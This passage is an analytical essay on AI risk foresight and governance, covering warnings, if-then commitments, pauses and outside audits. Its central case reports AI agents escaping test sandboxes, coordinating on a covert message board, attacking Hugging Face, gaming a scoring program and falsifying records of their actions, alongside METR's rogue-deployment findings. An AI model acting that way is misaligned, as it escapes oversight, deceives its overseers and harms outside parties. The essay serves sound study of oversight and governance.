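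The evidence for public audits by outsiders is better. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photo. An earlier audit had publicly named three companies whose programs did badly on darker-skinned women. All three released new versions, which cut the error rate for that group by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. Nobody had tested those two earlier, so they may have improved as well, but the comparison suggests that being named pushed the other three to act.

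Pilots can miss harms that are rare or slow. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a pilot with 1,000 users has an even chance of including none of them. A two-week pilot will also miss an attachment that takes three months to form.

Incident reports led to only partial changes in Grok. X limited image creation to paying users on January 8 and later barred requests to Grok's account on X for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok still produced sexualized images for 29 of 43 prompts when Reuters tested it again after the restrictions. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so the safeguard was possible. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that the problem had continued. To find out whether a fix worked, a deployer should repeat the original test, as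 Reuters did, instead of counting complaints, which may fall because people have given up complaining.

### Is it better to respond than to predict?

Some critics of foresight think companies should put less effort into predicting harm and more into noticing and correcting it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can't foresee a technology's effects while it is new and easy to change. By the time they know the effects, so many people depend on the technology that it is hard to change. He therefore favored technologies that society can correct easily. OpenAI ran into this problem when it replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model. Some users said they had lost a friend, and by October 2025 OpenAI was offering them friendlier personalities again.

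In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that a society that forbids every trial until someone proves it safe gives up the knowledge and wealth it would need to cope with dangers nobody predicted. He preferred resilience, the ability to recover from whatever happens, unless people can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it.

OpenAI made a similar case in 2022 for iterative deployment, which means releasing models in stages and learning from each. It wrote that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. OpenAI earns money from releasing models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its experience with GPT-3 supports it. The company started with a private beta, found that it had prepared for the wrong abuses, and adjusted before it opened access more widely.

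In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan gave resilience a wider meaning in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will come at the slower pace at which people and organizations change. They call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. On this view, a hospital that can restore its records after an attack is safer whichever model the attacker used and whether or not anyone predicted the attack.

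The main reply is that some harms can't be undone. OpenAI could restore an old version of GPT-4o, but that couldn't bring back users who had died. X could restrict Grok, but it couldn't delete images that strangers had already saved. A developer can't take back published model weights, and nobody could recall an engineered virus.

Gradual release also works only if each stage lasts longer than the harm takes to appear. Suppose a product seriously harms one user in 10,000, after a month of use. A company that waits a month with 10,000 users can expect about one case. If it multiplies its users by ten every week, it will have 100 million by the time the first case appears, and about 10,000 of them will suffer the same harm if they all keep using the product for a month.

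Both approaches therefore depend on some prediction. A developer that releases in stages still has to decide how long to wait, what to watch for, and which dangers are too severe to test on the public. Anthropic combined the two approaches in its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, which gave defenders a head start on attackers.

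## From warning to decision

A warning helps only if it reaches someone who has the authority to change training, safeguards or release, and who acts in time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had evidence for about six weeks that its models were getting out of their test environments, but it kept testing them until after they had broken into Hugging Face. Less than three weeks after disclosing this, OpenAI had another alarming finding and restricted work on Astra within a day, under a policy it had first published in 2023. Companies seem to act faster when they have decided in advance what a warning requires. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it came to think that keeping the promise would mean falling behind its competitors.

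### Why people don't act on warnings they have

Information is often split between teams. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo warning that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August, agents in Minneapolis arrested a suspicious flight student, Zacarias Moussaoui, but nobody had shown them the memo. Each lead looked minor alone. AI developers also split up information deliberately. In 2024 Anthropic planned several levels of clearance for sensitive data, which makes theft harder but also makes it harder for one team to learn what another has found.

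People also get used to small anomalies. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Hot gas in the space shuttle's booster rockets was damaging the rubber rings that sealed their joints. The first case, in 1981, surprised the engineers, but the shuttle had come back safely, so they studied the damage, judged it acceptable and flew again. Every safe return made the next damaged ring look more ordinary, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. In January 1986 a joint failed, and Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. Vaughan found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, so stricter obedience would not have saved the crew.

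The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that all four earlier launches at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of 20 warmer launches. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest launches all had damage. The people arguing about temperature missed this pattern because they had compared only the flights with damage.

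Stopping a test is also costly, and the cost is easier to see than the benefit. Suppose each stop costs a developer $50,000 in idle computers and lost time, and one alert in 100 comes before a breach that would cost $20 million. Stopping at every alert would cost $5 million for each breach prevented, a quarter of what the breach would cost. But the engineer on call would be wrong 99 times in 100, and colleagues would remember the delays. Unless the company has told her in advance to stop the test, she has good personal reasons to let it run.

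### OpenAI and Hugging Face

METR published a warning about this general kind of danger in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to protect them well against the companies' security measures. It expected that within months, new rogue deployments would be much harder to shut down.

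METR had a good deal of evidence for this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from a test environment or inventing results. But "plausibly" isn't a probability, so nobody can score the forecast. METR also acknowledged that companies could redact non-public information or leave the project without public notice. It said it had sometimes held back unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

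The events that led to the breach had already begun. On May 12, during training, one of OpenAI's agents left a note in a shared internal system asking other agents for a missing file. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they began using the system as a message board and found ways to reach the internet from environments OpenAI had meant to seal off. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

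| Date in 2026 | What happened | Time before the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | 41 to 46 days |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to agents using the message board and let the test continue | 14 days |
| July 5 | Security staff responded to an outage the agents had caused; the leaders of the response didn't know what the other team had seen in May | 6 days |
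| July 8 | Agents got around the repairs and started a new message board | 3 days |
| July 11–13 | The intrusion into Hugging Face was at its height | – |
| July 19 | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests | 8 days too late |

OpenAI therefore lost about six weeks of lead time counting from the first finding, or two weeks from the June alert. It needed very little of that time to act. When an alert came on July 19, it began stopping the tests that same day, so even the July 5 response would have been early enough to prevent the breach if the tests had then stayed off.

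OpenAI also took more than a week to learn what its agents had done. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the intruder had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on July 21.

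The July 5 response failed largely because information was split between teams. The responders treated the outage as an ordinary security problem. They removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the shared system, which incidentally erased the agents' messages, and the company resumed its hacking tests. The agents were back on the internet the day the rebuilt system was ready. If the responders had known that agents had been finding routes to the internet since May, they would have had a strong reason to keep the tests paused.

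The decision on June 27 looks more like NASA's. AI models often find ways to earn a good score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking, and OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the cases it has seen. A team that deals with cheating every week can easily mistake something worse for more of the same. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files, probed the limits of their tools and communicated without permission. They had sometimes earned rewards for getting around the rules. As with the shuttle's O-rings, the records contained evidence of a trend before anyone put it together.

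Outsiders can't judge the on-call staff fairly without knowing how many similar alerts had come to nothing. But an agent on the internet, when the company had tried to keep it off, was a strong signal because it meant the barrier had failed, whatever the agent intended. OpenAI concedes in its public summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Its technical report, as quoted by Axios, uses the milder "could have".

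Better technology would have helped, but less than acting on what people had already noticed. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The team had noticed the problem in May, about six weeks before the breach. OpenAI also improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they may do worse on new kinds of misbehavior.

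### What people had and hadn't foreseen

OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how the agents had behaved from July 7 to 13. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, later listed five things she had been very wrong about when she started. We can compare her list with what others had already described.

| What surprised Cotra | What people already knew |
|---|---|
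| About 1,200 separate agents found one another, and 700 of them took part in the attack | Single agents had escaped from tests before; nothing on this scale was public |
| Agents put more than 70,000 messages and files on one board in less than a week | An OpenAI team had seen an agent using an earlier message board in May |
| Agents could already produce the test's answers, and attacked mainly to learn how to fool the scoring program | Cheating on tests was common |
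| Agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group | Researchers had studied secret cooperation between AI systems |
| Agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small examples | METR had recorded simpler attempts to hide misbehavior |

The list is only a rough guide to what anyone could have predicted, because Cotra hadn't written a forecast before July and was comparing the evidence with the picture she had formed from early public accounts of the attack. But it does separate the cheating and escaping, which specialists had predicted and already seen agents do, from the surprising part, which was that hundreds of agents organized themselves into something like a research team.

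OpenAI could have prevented the organized attack without foreseeing it by stopping the tests once an agent had reached the internet, which happened by late May. Foresight might still have helped staff interpret the agents' messages. OpenAI says the people who led the July 5 response didn't recognize the significance of the communication between agents. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues had studied one form of such communication in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024). If the responders had had a threat model in which agents in separate tests pooled their discoveries, they would have known why an improvised message board was worse than an outage.

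Other developers also had evidence they hadn't noticed. In the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during tests. In Meta's case, an outside testing company had set up the test incorrectly, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). One of Anthropic's cases dated from January. If Anthropic had found it immediately and told other developers, OpenAI would have had more than five months' notice that a supposedly sealed test could do damage outside.

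### If-then commitments

A company can make a warning easier to act on by choosing its response in advance. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if necessary. Staff have less chance to get used to the danger because the company described it before anyone encountered it. They also don't have to win an argument about cost just before a release.

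In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic accepted that it would have to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than it could carry out the required safety procedures. PC Gamer quotes the wording in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The policy did affect what Anthropic built. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies with METR and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the written goal helped get many departments to cooperate on the filters. Those departments had other priorities and their own views of what was dangerous. Karnofsky is not a neutral witness, but he also admits he is unsure whether the filters deserved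 so much effort.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer commits it to a pause. It said the capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. A conditional commitment can't settle what to do when nobody can tell whether its condition has been met. In biology, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

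Anthropic had also hoped that governments would treat its thresholds as a reason to act, but the US federal government had not. The company doubted that it could provide the strongest safeguards alone, citing a report in which RAND judged that companies can't currently protect a model against theft by the world's most capable hacking agencies and would probably need the government's help. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years, and that the company could have met the requirements in that time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models about as severely.

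Another reason, which matters more for foresight, is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because, as GovAI explains, the declaration could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A company that ties a drastic action to a warning may therefore hear fewer warnings, even if nobody lies, because staff who dread the consequences can ask for one more test.

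The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a public list of safety goals, which it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. Within six weeks it reported meeting two of the goals. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but any company is free to do that, so outsiders learn nothing from the clarification about what Anthropic will do.

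Many people who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The second version had let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But Karnofsky concedes that outsiders could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast".

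GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favorably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to one that a company won't follow. They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments.

The critics are right about the main point, that a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the developer, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise as that situation drew nearer. But keeping the promise would not have helped much, because staff had reasons to avoid triggering it. A developer could instead commit to modest steps at early signs of danger, such as closer monitoring or fewer users, and require a pause only when the evidence is strong. It could also let an outside evaluator decide whether a model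 has reached a threshold, so that the people a pause would hurt don't make that judgment.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI kept a commitment of this kind in August. The day after concluding it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, OpenAI announced it was pausing internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company's Preparedness Framework called for this slowdown. OpenAI had published the first version of the policy 32 months earlier, well before any of its models came close to such abilities.

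OpenAI acted while it was still uncertain, which partly avoids the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic. Staff don't have to prove that a model is dangerous if doubt is enough to require safeguards. But it is easy to have doubts about a model, so a company will sometimes slow down for one that would have been harmless.

It is hard to say how much the policy contributed to the slowdown. OpenAI had admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach only 17 days before, and that pressure might have led it to slow down even without a policy. There is also little to compare the case with, since this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

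The slowdowns that summer and autumn had different causes.

| What the company did | What prompted it | Had it planned this response? |
|---|---|---|
| In July, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face breach | No |
| On August 7, OpenAI paused work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements | Test results and expert advice | Yes, in its Preparedness Framework |
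| On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, and kept its largest run on hold | Both the breach and the Astra finding | Partly |
| On November 30, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model | Its decision to require better security and alignment | No, but it says no incident prompted the delay |

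OpenAI gave both causes for the August pause in training, so nobody can say how long it would have lasted with only one of them. The breach clearly caused more disruption than the policy had provided for. Afterward, OpenAI had to review research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next Claude model is the clearest case of a company slowing down before anything had gone wrong with the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and other safety projects.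 Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

No published commitment required Anthropic to do any of this. It delayed a model nine months after giving up its promise to pause, and the delay counts against the most pessimistic reading of its new policy. But Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models only a few months earlier, and outsiders can't tell whether the break-ins influenced its decision to raise its standards.

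Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is a short time to improve security. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it grows by about 30% in six weeks. An outsider judging in January whether the delay had worked would need to know what standard Anthropic was trying to reach and whether it had reached it.

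OpenAI is also writing clearer rules for much smaller decisions, including when staff must escalate a concern, which teams have to respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. If its 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts had been in place on June 27, and OpenAI had put the June alert in that class, the test would have stopped two weeks before the breach. The on-call staff couldn't have kept it running by calling the alert false, because they had already traced it to real activity by agents. The rule would also help the engineer in the earlier example, because she would now need a reason to let the test run instead of a reason to stop it.

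### The dismissals at OpenAI

None of these rules helps if the person who notices a problem is afraid to mention it. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they had been involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

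OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were fired. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said they had broken its trust and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to study the breach, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI. According to a letter from the three researchers, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

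The public statements don't settle who is right. OpenAI did not specify what information the researchers had allegedly mishandled, and the researchers have an interest in their own version. Both accounts may be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality policy while doing valuable safety work. The dismissals are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI punishes dissent.

The dismissals may still have discouraged dissent. In their letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. An engineer who thinks she could lose her job for talking to METR may keep quiet even if the October dismissals were entirely justified.

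OpenAI could look for such an effect by tracking how many concerns its staff raise, but it would have to interpret the number carefully. In the 1990s, the management researcher Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in hospital units and found that better-led units reported more errors, apparently because nurses there felt safer admitting mistakes. A fall in concerns after October could therefore mean that staff felt less safe raising them.

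Anthropic has an anonymous channel through which staff can report possible violations of its safety policy, and in early 2026 it added a way to ask about them informally. American aviation goes further by letting pilots report safety problems to NASA instead of to the agency that licenses them. That agency generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. An AI developer could give its staff a similar right to take concerns to an outside evaluator, and agree in writing beforehand on what they may share.

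## When foresight becomes ritual

A company can employ forecasters, publish risk reports and rehearse emergencies, yet make the same decisions it would have made without them. Its foresight is then a ritual, kept up for appearance or compliance. AI developers' public documents show several signs of ritual. Anthropic is the hardest case to judge because outside reviewers rejected arguments in its risk reports, but the reports also disclosed failures that a company concerned only with appearances would probably have left out.

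### Why companies keep practices that change nothing

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders regard them as proper. A school or company with the right departments and plans finds it easier to get money, staff and the benefit of the doubt, whether or not the plans improve its work. When a structure would interfere with the work, the organization keeps it on paper and carries on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They added that decoupled organizations avoid close inspection, which would reveal the gap between structure and practice. This can happen without anyone lying, and the foresight staff may be sincere and good at their jobs.

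In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), Martha Feldman and James March asked why organizations collect so much information they don't use. They pointed out that managers often gather information after they have made a decision, then ask for more. One reason is that gathering information makes a manager look careful. If her decision goes wrong, she can point to the study she commissioned. But Feldman and March also gave a more innocent explanation, which is that organizations watch for surprises. Most of this watching turns up nothing, so an unused forecast is only weak evidence of ritual.

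Lee Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) is about plans for disasters that nobody knows how to manage. Clarke called these plans fantasy documents. One of his cases is the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. Alyeska, the company that ran the oil terminal, had promised in its plan to get equipment to a spill within about five hours. But the barge for the equipment was out of service when the tanker ran aground, and the first equipment took more than 12 hours to arrive. Even a prompt response would have left most of the oil in the water, because nobody had ever recovered most of a spill that large at sea. Clarke found that planners often treat an unfamiliar disaster as a bigger version of one they have handled. An AI developer would make this mistake if it planned to treat a model that had copied itself to outside computers like an ordinary computer virus.

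In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power described how auditing spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors can't examine everything an organization does, so they check whether it has a system for controlling itself. The organization responds by producing records an auditor can check, and the auditor's approval reassures people about work the auditor never looked at. An auditor could confirm that an AI developer had held all twelve monthly risk meetings without learning whether anyone there had predicted anything correctly.

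### Five signs of ritual

These theories suggest five signs that outsiders can look for.

| Sign | Why it suggests ritual | Evidence from AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody scores the forecasts | The company can't learn which methods work | OpenAI and Anthropic have published warnings too vague to score |
| No decision changes | The company would have done the same without the practice | OpenAI restricted work on Astra under its framework, which counts against ritual |
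| The authors can't delay a release | Managers can ignore them | OpenAI's safety advisers can only make recommendations |
| Thresholds are vague | The company can always decide it hasn't reached one | Anthropic found its own thresholds ambiguous when its models came close to them |
| No outsider checks the work | Any gap between paper and practice stays hidden | METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports |

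OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is unusually explicit about the third sign. The company's leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without it, and the framework says the group cannot "filibuster". Advisers without a veto can still influence the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them. But if the leaders want to release a model and the board doesn't intervene, the people who assessed its risks can't stop the release.

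An outsider needs a long record to learn much from the second sign. If a serious review would change one release in ten, a company would still make five releases in a row without a change 59% of the time, and 20 in a row 12% of the time. For a developer that releases a few models a year, convincing evidence of ritual would take several years to accumulate, unless the developer also published the cases in which reviewers asked for a change and were overruled.

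### The impact statements at NeurIPS

AI researchers have already tried compulsory foresight once. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical questions and possible good and bad consequences for society. The ordinary reviewers judged papers only on technical merit, so a thoughtless statement couldn't get a good paper rejected. Separate ethics reviewers looked at flagged papers, and the organizers rejected a handful of these.

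*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analyzes a sample of the statements. Some statements described specific harms and who might suffer them, while others were general enough to fit almost any paper. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) draws on the statements from all the accepted papers. It reports that researchers' willingness to discuss harms as well as benefits varied with their field and employer, and concludes that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion.

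In 2021 the organizers replaced the separate statement with a checklist on responsible research, which included a question about whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. The checklist gave authors more guidance, which many had lacked. But an author can tick a box with even less thought than writing a vague paragraph takes.

Neither study tested whether the authors' predictions were correct, though enough time has now passed to check. OpenAI made its correct predictions about abuse in the broader impacts section of its GPT-3 paper, which appeared at that conference. A required statement can therefore contain real foresight. But OpenAI had published warnings about misuse before NeurIPS required them, so the requirement probably wasn't the reason for its predictions.

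### What happened to OpenAI's promises

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) promised most of what a specialist in corporate foresight would ask for. A dedicated team would study how dangerous capabilities grew with scale and forecast them early enough for the company to prepare. It would also search continually for "unknown unknowns", kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet listed. The company revised the framework in April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it complies with new laws.

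| | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Regular forecasts to gain lead time | Forecasts can trigger earlier tests and safeguards, but no regular process | No forecasting process described |
| Unknown risks | A continual search | Five named areas for further research | A process for identifying risks, with four named categories |
| Reports | Monthly, to advisers, leaders and the board | Before each major release | A decision every six months on whether to update reports on the most capable models |
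| Emergency drills | At least yearly | Deprioritized in favor of continuous red teaming | A written incident response plan |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are feasible | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | Handled under other policies | Back as "harmful manipulation", without risk tiers |

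OpenAI therefore promises less foresight in the later documents than it did in the first. The 2025 version also made it harder for a poorly understood danger to get full attention. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, including that the company can measure it. An unfamiliar danger will often fail that test at first because nobody has built a way to measure it. OpenAI can put such a danger in one of its research categories, but only after someone notices it.

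These documents show what OpenAI has promised in public, which may differ from what it does. It may have kept forecasting after it stopped describing a regular process, as its 2025 warnings about biology and hacking suggest. It may also never have written the monthly reports it promised in 2023. Those reports were to be internal, so outsiders cannot check.

The organization of the work has changed too. OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the Preparedness team still exists, but as Constantin notes, they agree that senior staff now handle biology, hacking and other subjects separately. OpenAI said in a statement that these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Specialists may well do better work on the risks they know, but the arrangement makes it less clear who looks for risks outside those subjects. In 2023, OpenAI's first framework gave that job to one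 team. After the Hugging Face breach, Pachocki said of AI that "you should expect the unexpected" (quoted in Constantin).

One revision made the framework stricter. In 2023, a model was Critical in hacking if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", a standard that even an extremely dangerous model might not meet. The 2025 version requires only that it do so in many well-defended critical systems. OpenAI relied on almost exactly this ability when it designated Astra as Critical. Under the older wording, it could more easily have argued that Astra did not meet the standard.

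The 2025 version still didn't specify safeguards for Critical capabilities, where they mattered most. For each kind of Critical capability, it required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified adequate ones. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It announced a rewrite on August 18, 2026, eleven days after disclosing that Astra might already be Critical. The threshold changed a decision, as intended, but OpenAI had forecast its own readiness badly.

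In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-backed arguments that engineers use to show that aircraft and nuclear plants are safe enough. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star".

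Safety cases can also become rituals. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Engineers had finished its safety case the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and left roughly 40% of the hazards they had listed unresolved. An AI developer can guard against this by giving its safety case to someone whose job is to prove it wrong.

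### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. They must also run a structured search for other risks, write scenarios, and run open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behavior.

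The Code also requires each signatory to forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has already reached, and to explain its assumptions and uncertainty. The forecast can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, so someone could score its accuracy.

Outsiders may never see these estimates, because signatories send the full framework to the EU's AI Office and publish at most a summary. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as such a summary, so the company may have given the AI Office forecasts that the public version leaves out. Officials can learn which developers are able to predict their own progress by comparing each estimate with the date the model arrived. Only confirming that each framework contains an estimate would be the kind of ritual Power described.

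California's law requires less foresight because developers don't have to say when they expect to reach a dangerous capability. Large frontier developers must publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The law covers "foreseeable and material" risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

A developer that breaks its own framework can be liable for up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it is not yet clear exactly what counts as a violation. The penalty makes promises more credible, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague. Missing one month would break the promise "we will test every model monthly," so a company takes less legal risk by writing "we may run additional tests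 as appropriate," which it could hardly break.

Even so, legal compliance seems to have widened what OpenAI covers. Its Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas its legal framework uses 50 deaths and $1 billion. Manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its tracked risks in 2025, returned because the EU's rules cover it. OpenAI says its work on assessing manipulation is still at an early stage. A company that adds a category only because it has to may never do much about it, but OpenAI now at least has to explain its approach.

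The Code also requires signatories to make someone responsible for checking that their risk processes work and reporting the results to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that anyone was checking whether developers complied with their own safety frameworks. They compare audits of a model, of the systems around it, and of the company's decision-making. Audits of decision-making cost the least, cause the least delay, and produce results that stay valid longest, so a company that wanted to satisfy a regulator with little disruption would naturally start with them, even though they examine the model least directly. Gomez and colleagues also estimate that major releases are about 110 days apart, so an auditor who came once a year would find three new models since the last visit.

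### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues graded twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on every criterion, quoting the relevant text and explaining their reasoning each time. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

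Most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks. All of them scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. These are three of the signs of ritual, or close to it, in documents meant to explain how the companies would prevent catastrophes.

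The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that adopted the best practice from existing developers' frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so lack of knowledge can't explain the whole shortfall. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring involves judgment and that they scored what companies had written, which may not match what the companies do. Their standard comes from an earlier paper led by one of them, so another group might have weighted the criteria differently.

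The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers practices as well as documents. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, used 37 indicators to collect evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. Five of the companies also answered its survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
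|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

No company got a lower grade for its safety framework than it did overall, and four got a higher one. This is consistent with the companies' policies being better than their practice, though the reviewers may have graded frameworks more leniently. The experts' main complaint was about weakened commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all softened or withdrawn promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a dangerous limit.

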